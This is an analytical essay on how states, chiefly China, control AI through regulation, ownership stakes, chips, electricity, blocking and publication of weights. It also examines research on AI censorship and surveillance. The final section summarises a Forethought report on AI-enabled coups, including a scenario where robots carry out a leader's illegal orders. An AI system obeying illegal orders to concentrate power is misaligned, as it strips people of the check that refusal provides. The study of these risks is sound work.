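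Less than two weeks later, the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* relays that officials went to both companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff. They reportedly feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States in breach of Chinese data law. According to Bai, the CAC first summoned all seven companies, then concentrated on two because of the detailed examples in Anthropic's report, including one about a user probably linked to the Chinese military. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba's much larger campaign was not the focus. By 24 September there was no penalty, and neither company had commented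 publicly.

The accusation comes from a competitor, and the account of the investigation comes from unnamed sources. If both are right, Chinese citizens were getting answers from an American model that no Chinese official had approved. The 2024 document requires a company that builds on someone else's model to use one that has gone through the filing process. Years of filings and set questions had not exposed the practice, and the CAC apparently acted only after a foreign company published the evidence, though it then moved quickly.

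### A seat inside the company

A state can place people inside a company to learn more than the company reports to regulators. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to let it operate. According to Party figures from 2017, about 73% of private companies had one. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In private companies, its formal powers are much weaker and it often organises study sessions and charity work, but it gives the Party a channel for information, and its secretary may also be a senior manager.

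Since the late 2010s the Chinese state has also bought small stakes with special rights, which journalists call golden shares. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake carried the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and a CAC official took the seat. A similar 1% stake in the Chinese operating company of Weibo, a social media platform, also came with a board seat.

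The 1% stake hardly matters, because the state could already shut either company's apps. The state gains a director who can learn about a product before launch and object while it is still easy to change. Companies also benefit, because an official who has approved a decision will find it awkward to punish them for it. ByteDance's golden share predates Doubao by two years, and there seems to be no public evidence that the director has intervened over the chatbot. A director could read an article before it was published, but not every answer a model might give.

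### Public money

Public money affects w, the reward for going along in the obedience condition, while approval and punishment affect c, the cost of disobeying. In January 2025 Chinese state investors set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan for the AI industry, and in March the government announced a venture capital fund meant to attract a trillion yuan for AI and other technologies over twenty years. City governments invest too. Within a few weeks in early 2025, Zhipu, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, raised money from investors backed by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

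The state is also a big customer. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). All the companies had contracts with public security agencies, but some agencies had more surveillance cameras, and so more data to share. Companies whose contracts came with more data went on to release more new software, including products for private customers. So a police contract can be worth more to a company than the payment, and a company that loses one also loses data that may go to a competitor.

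Subsidies give a state little influence over a company that has enough money of its own. DeepSeek, for example, built the models that made it famous with money from its founder's hedge fund. Taking state money can also bring risks abroad. The United States put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, saying it had helped China's military modernise, which Zhipu denied. A company that wants foreign customers or American chips has good reason to keep its distance from officials.

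### Chips

Advanced AI needs a great deal of computing, so anyone who controls the chips controls how much computing a company can do. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.79 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which works out to about 57 days. The same run would have taken nearly four months with half as many chips, and more than three years with a twentieth as many, by which time the model would have been badly out of date.

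China's government controls only part of the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the best ones in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, for which it needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money.

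In 2025 the American and Chinese governments both interfered with sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Washington stopped sales in April and agreed to resume them in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In November, Reuters reported that China had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete.

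Beijing wants Chinese companies to stop depending on Nvidia, whose sales to China Washington can block, but its pressure to use Chinese chips can set them back. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a successor to R1 on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips only to run the finished model. This account relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with an American official's estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

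Restricting chips works slowly, since chips already in a data centre keep running for years. Halving a company's chips also makes its models weaker or delays them, but doesn't make them more obedient. US chip controls have made Chinese AI more expensive to build, but they haven't changed Doubao's answers about Tiananmen.

### Electricity

A state that owns the grid can also use electricity prices to influence which chips companies buy. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Those with foreign chips did not qualify. Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and the discount offset that disadvantage.

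The best evidence of what happens when a state cuts off power comes from Bitcoin mining, which also fills warehouses with computers. China's central government called for a crackdown in May 2021, and provinces cut miners off within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell from nearly half in April to almost nothing in July. By September it was back above a fifth, apparently because miners had found ways to hide. A large AI data centre would be harder to hide than a shed of mining machines, but computers in a hidden shed could run a small model.

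### Borrowed chips and borrowed models

China's position is unusual. Most authoritarian governments depend much more on other countries, either for chips or for the models themselves.

Russia has capable engineers and strong control over its AI companies, but it lacks hardware. The state owns most of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which makes the chatbot GigaChat. Yandex, the main search company, passed from a Dutch parent to Russian investors in 2024. Western sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine cut off official supplies of advanced chips, so Russian companies rely on older stock and on imports through third countries. They can save a lot of computing by starting from another company's model, and Yandex said it had trained YandexGPT 5 Pro from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen.

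Iran has fewer AI firms, chips and models to control. American sanctions keep chips out, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. In March 2025 Iranian officials presented a national AI platform that they said used open-source software and would keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. That would be useful to the government, which cuts the connection during protests.

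The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, but they need American permission to buy advanced American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 had already promised to phase out its Chinese hardware to keep its American partners.

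A government that borrows chips has to stay on good terms with the lender if it wants more. Open-weight models leave it less dependent on the supplier. Once Yandex or an Iranian university has a copy of Qwen's weights, Alibaba cannot switch the model off, and the recipient can fine-tune it to follow its own government's official line. But the recipient also inherits whatever Alibaba trained into the model, and still has to wait for someone else to publish a better one.

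### Blocking foreign chatbots

A state gains little from tightly controlling its own companies' chatbots if citizens can use foreign ones. Under Article 20 of China's 2023 measures, if a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC tells the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it, which in practice includes the national firewall. In February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and the financial company Ant Group not to offer the public access to ChatGPT. That August, shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store and told developers they needed a licence.

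OpenAI also restricted access from its side. It had never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began cutting off Chinese developers who had been reaching its models through other routes. Determined users can still get through with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location. If Anthropic's report is right, Chinese AI companies were also getting around such restrictions on a huge scale, using fraudulent accounts. But the block keeps foreign chatbots away from most ordinary people, who won't go to that trouble when Doubao is free and works well.

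A government can block a chatbot until its owner changes it. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so a day later, after people had used it to make sexual images of real women and children. Within a week, X, the social network where Grok operates, had restricted the editing of pictures of real people. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia at the start of February, after X had promised further safeguards. Both countries hold competitive elections, but an authoritarian government could use the same procedure.

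The owner might have given way without them, because regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were also pressing it. Governments with small markets usually have less to bargain with, and they do better when many others share their complaint, as happened here. If a lone dictator asks for more favorable answers about himself, the owner may prefer to leave, and the dictator must then decide whether his citizens can do without the product. When Grok insulted Turkey's president in 2025, a Turkish court blocked only the posts.

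### Why nobody can recall published weights

None of these measures works well on a model whose weights are already public. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025. They take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive and takes about an hour and a half to download at one gigabit per second. The licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. A copy runs without contacting DeepSeek, so the company can't find it, update it or turn it off.

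Deleting a model's original weights would achieve very little once copies have spread. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model on request, and about a week later somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already passed them on, and within weeks developers were running versions of the model on laptops. Meta couldn't stop the spread even though it is one of the richest companies in the world and had the law on its side.

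China's 2025 standard covers models that run on a user's own device. Whenever the device goes online, the company must send it updated keyword lists, and the company must also keep safety logs. These requirements are feasible for a phone assistant that comes with an official app. They have no effect on someone who has downloaded only the weights, whether Chinese weights or those of R1 1776, Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1 without the political refusals.

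Few individuals can run the full R1 at home because it needs a server with several very expensive chips, but they can rent such a server abroad or use a smaller model that fits on a laptop. The smaller model will be worse, but explaining what happened in 1989 or helping to write a leaflet doesn't require a very capable one.

A state has real power over a model's weights only before they are published. China could order its companies to keep their best models private, and it already has a list of technologies that need a licence for export. It added recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok. The 2023 measures apply to services for the mainland public and do not seem to reach a company that only uploads its weights to a foreign website. Requiring a licence for such uploads would have a downside for China, because open weights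 have won its companies users all over the world, including governments that would never send their data to a server in Beijing. It also would not remove the copies of earlier models that people already have.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Democracies use some of the same levers, but a company there may be able to fight back in public, as Anthropic did in the United States. In July 2025 it signed a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement, while the department wanted companies to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets on their own and that mass surveillance threatens privacy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the restrictions.

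In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and declared it a supply chain risk. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that the label is more usual for companies linked to foreign adversaries and that Anthropic is the first American company to receive it. Military contractors now have to certify that they don't use Claude in their work for the defence department. Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic remove its limits. Amodei pointed out that the department was calling Claude both a danger to national security and essential to it.

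Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. One law focuses on adversaries who might sabotage government systems, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative American site PJ Media. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under this law was unlawful. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called it "unlawful retaliation". She found that officials had wanted to make a "public example" of the company for criticising them, and had no real reason to think that it would sabotage its model.

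The other law is broader, covering any person able to disrupt or manipulate a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

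Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain*, which appears to reprint an ABC News report, quotes the passage. The department's spokesman said the ruling "completely validates" its position. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

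The department's worry is reasonable up to a point. An army that depends on a model whose maker can restrict it has given that maker some say over its operations, and the army is free to buy from another company. But the designation also controls what other companies may use when they work for the department. The judges disagreed about whether the law allows this when the company has stated its restrictions openly.

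The court rulings left Anthropic worse off than before the dispute, but much better off than the government had intended. Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Now the defence department can exclude it, but other agencies can still buy it. The government also had to give reasons that judges could examine, whereas China's planning agency undid Meta's purchase of Manus in a single sentence that gave no reason. Neither court ordered Anthropic to change its model, and the company has kept both limits.

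Publicity also had effects. On the day of the ban, OpenAI signed a contract with the defence department. After critics complained that the contract left room for domestic surveillance, the company reopened it and explicitly prohibited deliberately using its systems to spy on Americans. Claude's app went to the top of Apple's American download chart within days of the ban. Hegseth and Trump had announced their decision on social media in angry terms, which can't have helped the government persuade Judge Lin that the decision rested on a sober assessment of sabotage.

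A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have much less ability to resist the state. Article 7 of China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese AI company refusing such a request and then suing, though outsiders would probably not hear of a quiet refusal.

### The levers side by side

The table gives rough speeds for the levers described above, assuming a state like China that already has the necessary laws and officials.

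| Lever | What it controls | Speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Which chatbots the public can use, and roughly what they refuse | Months | Companies write their own test questions and may route users to another model |
| Suspension or removal from app stores | Whether a service keeps running | Hours to days | Useful services stop as well |
| Party committees and golden shares | Inside information and some say over decisions | Years to set up, then quick | An insider can't foresee what a model will answer |
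| State funds and contracts | Which companies grow, and whose chips and data they use | Months to years | Companies with their own money can decline |
| Chips | How much AI a country can train and run | Months to years | Foreign suppliers hold much of the supply, and existing chips keep working |
| Electricity | Whether a large data centre operates | Minutes for one site, weeks for a country | Small sites can hide |
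| Blocking foreign chatbots | What most residents can easily reach | Hours to days | VPNs, fraudulent accounts and downloaded models |
| Pressing foreign owners | Particular answers or functions | Days to weeks | The owner may prefer to leave a small market |
| Licensing the publication of weights | Future models | Immediate for unpublished models | Existing copies stay in circulation |

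## Does rule by fear spoil the information AI learns from?

China's government has a lot of control over which companies train AI models and what their chatbots refuse, but much less over whether the models' training text reflects what people think. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression therefore makes AI a less effective tool for repression. He called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", after Wintrobe's point that people tell a feared ruler little of the truth.

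### Training a censor on cautious posts

A censorship program is usually a classifier, software that sorts posts into categories. Engineers train it on posts labelled forbidden or harmless until its labels match theirs. It then does well on new posts that resemble the old ones. But people who fear punishment write in code, leave out angry remarks or post nothing. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, surveyed 526 users of the Chinese social network Weibo about how they censor themselves when they post, repost or comment, and how they get around the censors. When many users hold back, the training data contain few examples of the posts the program most needs to recognise.

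Yang tested this on ten million Weibo posts. According to Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Yang scored the posts with a political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company, so his method was close to what real censors use. In his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. The drop was larger in crises, when people say things they normally hide.

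Even a modest drop in the software's accuracy could matter a great deal in a crisis. Suppose people write 10,000 forbidden posts on an ordinary day and the software misses 2%, so 200 get through. If they write 500,000 during a crisis and it misses 6%, 30,000 get through, three times as many as if its accuracy had not dropped.

Adding more Weibo posts barely improved accuracy, because a larger dataset still lacks whatever users don't write. Adding Chinese-language Twitter posts about similar subjects improved it significantly, because people there wrote things that Weibo users kept to themselves. Posts from free countries can therefore help authoritarian governments censor.

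Foreign text is only a partial substitute. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, notes that people in China discuss politics in slang and coded references that differ sharply from what appears on Western platforms, and that foreign workers hired to label such posts often can't decode them. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible so that they don't teach the censors new codes.

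Yang's experiment relies on one company's model, whose scores may not match what the authorities would want removed. Automated censorship can also be useful despite a loss of accuracy. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) describes a classifier that predicted which Weibo posts the censors had removed. All the posts contained sensitive keywords, so a list of words would not have been enough to identify the removed ones. The classifier did significantly better than non-experts.

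### What the ruler can still see

A ruler loses less information by deleting a post than by frightening its author into silence, because the platform can keep a copy of what it deletes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) shows mathematically that the makers of a text classifier can correct for distorted data if they know the rates of distortion. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about a planned strike and the platform deletes 800. The platform knows that it deleted four in five, so it can count each remaining post five times. If users had instead held back 800 posts, nobody would know how many times to count the 200 that remained.

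A regime that lets people talk can learn a great deal with simple software. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed protests, strikes or accusations of corruption. They report in ProMarket that, in a test on 545 events, counting keywords was enough to predict large protests and strikes one day ahead with "excellent accuracy".

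This seems to contradict Yang, but censors at the time mostly left criticism up, so the ruler kept much of the information that Yang expects him to lose. Weibo was unusually lively in those years, and the government began a crackdown on its most popular commentators in 2013.

### Ten dissidents in a million

Even a program trained on honest data makes mistakes, and somebody has to decide which kind to risk. If software gives every resident a political risk score from 0 to 100, police who investigate everyone above 60 will catch more real organisers, but also bother more innocent people, than police who investigate only those above 90. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. False alarms waste police time and create grievances, while misses leave real opponents free to organise.

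Because active dissidents are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It flags about ten real threats but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flag in a thousand is right.

The arithmetic of rare events depends on accuracy, and raising accuracy greatly changes the result, contrary to Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events."

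| Accuracy | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.99% | About 10 | About 100 | 9% |
| 99.9999% | About 10 | About 1 | 91% |

In this population, one person in 100,000 is a real threat, so most flags are right once the system wrongly flags fewer than one innocent person in 100,000. The claim that better AI cannot help therefore holds only if accuracy stays well short of that level. Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons to expect this: people adapt, and officials distort the data.

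People adapt by inventing slang, leaving their phones at home and moving to private chats, so a model trained on last month's behaviour predicts this month's poorly. But hiding also makes it harder to organise. A code word that only six friends understand is safe but can't draw a crowd to a protest, and once it has spread far enough to do that, the censors can learn it too. Adaptation protects small groups and gives everyone else some time, and a few days can be enough for a protest to grow.

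Distorted reporting is a problem, but AI might reduce some of it. A local official who wants to look competent can leave a protest out of his report, and one who wants to look vigilant can exaggerate a threat. Cameras and phone records could give Beijing information that doesn't pass through local officials. Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, San Diego, says in Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that a government that relies on machines for surveillance depends less on people with their own motives. But officials and the companies that sell the software would still decide which past cases to call threats, and the software would learn their biases.

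A stronger reason to doubt that prediction will ever get that good is that many people who join a protest did not know a week earlier that they would. Two people may have identical records, and only one may happen to walk past the crowd. A ruler who governs by fear would also struggle to find out how accurate his system was, because he doesn't have enough people he knows to be harmless to test it on. To be 95% confident that it flags fewer than one in a million innocent people, he would have to test it on about three million such people without a single false flag.

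A regime may still be able to live with many false alarms. If an official spends half an hour on each of the 10,010 people flagged at 99% accuracy, the reviews take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half full-time staff for a year. Covering China's 1.4 billion people once would take about 3,500 staff, which the state could easily afford, though weekly scans would take far more. Review only helps if the official can tell innocent people from dissidents, and he may treat doubtful cases as dissidents to be safe. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, tells Truex that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid a single miss, which in practice has meant mass internment.

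Misses and false alarms also matter less when the opposition is large. If 50,000 people in a million were ready to protest, a system with 99% accuracy would correctly flag 49,500 of them and wrongly flag 9,500 others. Most flags would be right, but the police would have to deal with 59,000 people.

### Red codes in Henan

Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's Health Code as evidence. This phone software gave people a green, yellow or red status during the zero-Covid years. A red code could confine people to their homes, often without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2020 the Chinese news site Jiemian reported that some users had ended up in quarantine because of errors in phone location data.

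The most notorious case began in 2022, when rural banks in Henan province froze customers' accounts after a corruption scandal. Many depositors who set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their health codes had turned red, which restricted their travel. The city's disciplinary authorities later announced that officials had given 1,317 depositors red codes, and they punished five officials. Depositors still protested in Zhengzhou that July, and the protest ended in violence.

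This is weak evidence for the calibration dilemma, because officials gave the depositors red codes on purpose. They were not false alarms from a badly chosen threshold. The Health Code mostly applied rules about where people had been and whether they had tested positive, and it did not predict anyone's politics. The case is better evidence that officials will corrupt a system's data when it suits them, and that a tool built for one kind of control can easily be used for another. Afterward, anyone with a red code could reasonably wonder whether it was related to the virus.

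Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that rigid controls produce "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls until people rebel, then abruptly loosens them. In November 2022, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the movement had grown over months despite extensive online censorship and surveillance.

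Surveillance clearly didn't prevent those protests, but it is less clear that software errors caused them. The lockdowns confined whole cities, including people whose codes were correct. Pan thinks the backlash came because the policy hurt so much of the population, and is not sure false positives would cause a backlash if they affected only a few people. Roberts adds that more accurate surveillance might provoke less anger, which could make the surveillance stronger. If they are right, better AI would help the regime more than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest, even if it still made mistakes.

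### Does surveillance AI prevent unrest?

The main evidence that it does comes from another study of China's facial recognition industry by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, this time with Andrew Kao. *AI-tocracy*, the Harvard Fairbank Center's summary of a talk by David Yang, reports that local unrest leads the authorities to buy more AI for public security, and that these purchases reduce later unrest.

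The economists compared 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. The episodes came from GDELT, a database that collects events from news reports. In the quarter after an episode, local agencies bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras. ScienceBlog quotes Beraja as saying the buyers include "municipal police departments".

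Showing that the purchases worked is harder, because protests often die down by themselves. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials can't control. They found that weather that normally encourages unrest had less effect in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere, even after allowing for differences in wealth.

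The study is good evidence that facial recognition discourages protest, but the researchers say they cannot estimate the size of the effect precisely. Places that buy many cameras may also hire more police or frighten local journalists, and protests that go unreported would probably not appear in GDELT.

The result is compatible with Eddie Yang's because facial recognition does a different job from a censor. It matches a face in a crowd with a photograph on file, so people can't evade it by keeping their opinions to themselves, although a mask helps. In the obedience condition, cameras raise p, the chance of getting caught, but give the ruler no information about b, how much people want to disobey. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify people the state already suspects, but their objection applies to software that sifts through millions of people with no known history of dissent.

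Cameras can also deter people who wrongly believe that they work. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard might be watching any inmate at any time. They expect the bluff to fail as people see the technology make mistakes. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop women from going out bareheaded, and in January 2026 millions of Iranians joined protests in every province. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Identifying people with software does not ensure that a regime can arrest them.

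Other evidence from China suggests that surveillance leaves even people who would never protest worse off. Xu, who worked with Pan on the audit of Chinese chatbots, compared changes in counties that received digital surveillance systems at different times. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a ruler who can't tell his enemies from other people has to keep everyone reasonably content, but one who can identify his enemies can repress them and spend less on everyone else.

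Protests can fall even when people are no happier, and the ruler then has one less way to learn that they are unhappy. That may not endanger him, since Gehlbach and colleagues found that a harsher ruler can know less and still be safer.

### Models that have read the world's text

Yang's 2023 experiment tested a system trained to recognise sensitive posts, and text from outside China improved its accuracy. A regime can now use a general language model, which has already learned from text from many countries, so the remedy from his experiment seems to be built in.

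There are signs that Chinese censors are trying to use language models to find sensitive posts. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that a dataset left on an unsecured server contained instructions for a model to do this. The dataset held 300 gigabytes and 133,000 pieces of content, according to Global Voices (2025). *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship* lists pollution, labour disputes, rural poverty, Taiwan and satire about current leaders among the subjects to flag. Satire often contains no forbidden words, so a keyword filter tends to miss it. Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher who examined the dataset, told TechCrunch it was "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates wanted to use language models for repression. The dataset does not show how well the system worked.

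Language models can judge plainly worded text in context, as three of the Chinese models did when Liu and colleagues had them classify requests. A censor can also have a model write thousands of fictional complaints or calls to protest, then train a smaller, cheaper classifier on them. That would fill some of the gap in the data that self-censorship leaves, but only with the kinds of dissent the model can generate.

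Censorship also affects what language models read. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and that the government-backed encyclopaedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained a set of word embeddings on each encyclopaedia. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The two sets associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action.

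This bias matters more for a chatbot that answers questions than for a model that censors. A model trained mostly on official praise of the Party can still detect attacks on it, and the contrast may even make them easier to detect. The problem is probably more serious in languages with little text from free countries. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, has a chapter on using language models to monitor public opinion in ethnic minority languages. In at least one of these languages, Uyghur, state media make up a large share of the web text.

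Training a model to avoid politics can also make it a worse censor. Doubao, for example, would not even classify many requests. Roberts has found that DeepSeek won't answer some questions about Chinese legal documents, and Pan lost a whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up. Roberts suggests that Yang's argument still applies here, because a model that "doesn't do politics very well" could fail a government that relies on it. But the state doesn't have to use the public version. Its engineers can fine-tune a copy to classify sensitive text instead of refusing, much as Perplexity removed R1's refusals.

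New events are harder for censors to prepare for. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes how discussion of "150 years old" spiked on Chinese platforms before censors quickly suppressed it. One WeChat user's joke about immortality vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague he had sent it to. Law argues that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read", but this underrates models that can interpret something new. With a few news reports in its prompt, a good model could probably work out why people were holding up blank paper. Somebody would still have to decide whether to block every picture of blank paper, including harmless ones such as a stationery shop's product photos.

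So newer models weaken Yang's result for recognising forbidden speech, though nobody seems to have repeated his experiment with them. These models do much less to help a ruler learn what people think but don't write. A model trained on every tweet by Chinese exiles could recognise a call to protest in Zhengzhou, but it could not count the residents who silently agreed with it.

Chatbots might change that, because people ask them things they would never post. A company that stores those conversations would have a better record of people's private worries than any opinion poll could provide. Chinese rules already require such companies to report users who break the law with their services. But the record would be useful only while people trusted the chatbot, and a few publicised arrests could make them as careful with it as they are on Weibo.

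## Can AI replace the officials and soldiers a regime depends on?

A ruler who could read all his subjects' chatbot conversations would still need people to arrest his opponents, and those people could turn on him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth, and uprisings seldom succeed while soldiers keep shooting at the protesters. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler might escape most of this danger.

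### A general who refused and a colonel who stalled

In May 1989, students demanding political reform occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and Communist Party leaders decided to impose martial law. Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force stationed about 150 kilometres south of the capital. On 18 May his superiors gave him an oral order to send in about 15,000 troops, and he refused to lead them. In a recording of his court martial, which appeared online in November 2025, he told the judges that the protests needed a political solution, and that a commander who handled the job badly could go down in history as a criminal. He was sentenced to five years in prison. The 38th went to Beijing under other officers, and on the night of 3 June its soldiers shot people at Muxidi, west of the square, in some of the worst killing of the crackdown.

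Three years earlier, soldiers' refusals to attack had helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled the Philippines for two decades. After he claimed victory in a fraudulent election in February 1986, his defence minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces rebelled and shut themselves in two military camps in Manila. Hundreds of thousands of civilians filled the avenue outside. A marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, had howitzers trained on one of the camps when he received the order to fire. He kept answering that his men were still positioning the guns and looking for maps. Helicopter crews sent to attack the rebels landed among them and changed sides, and Marcos fled the following night.

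Xu refused almost alone, so the army only had to find another commander. Suppose a regime has 20 units and needs ten of them to clear a square. If each unit has a 70% chance of obeying, whatever the others do, at least ten will obey about 98% of the time. Scattered refusals therefore rarely stop a crackdown. Refusals are much more dangerous to a ruler when they spread, because each unit that refuses makes it safer for the next one to refuse.

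### A workforce loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how machines could end this dependence. The report notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. If AI systems and robots could do all that work, and a leader could have them trained to obey him alone, he would no longer need to persuade or frighten people into doing it. Strikes would achieve little because machines could do the strikers' jobs, and he could eventually replace even the people who had helped him.

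Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people would press for systems that follow the law. But in one of its scenarios, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots then carry out his illegal orders. A dictator would find it easier to get this obedience, since no independent court or newspaper could object if he told the engineers to put him first.

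The argument depends on AI systems that surpass top human experts, which do not exist yet. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies might run 1 to 10 billion copies of such systems, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the human brain for a given amount of computing, and the chips of the leading AI companies, which Iran and Russia do not have. But a ruler needs far fewer workers than that. At five workers per copy, 200,000 copies could do the work of a million officials. If such systems existed, a shortage of chips would probably not stop a middling power from automating its ministries.

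Soldiers are harder to replace than officials because AI would need robot bodies to do their work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A robot on duty round the clock would cost about $158,000 a year at $18 an hour, and less than $9,000 at $1. Many regimes pay conscripts so little that robots would be attractive only at the lower price. Robots would also have to be capable enough. A riot policeman may have to chase someone up a staircase, handcuff him without killing him and get him into a van, and no robot on sale can do that reliably.

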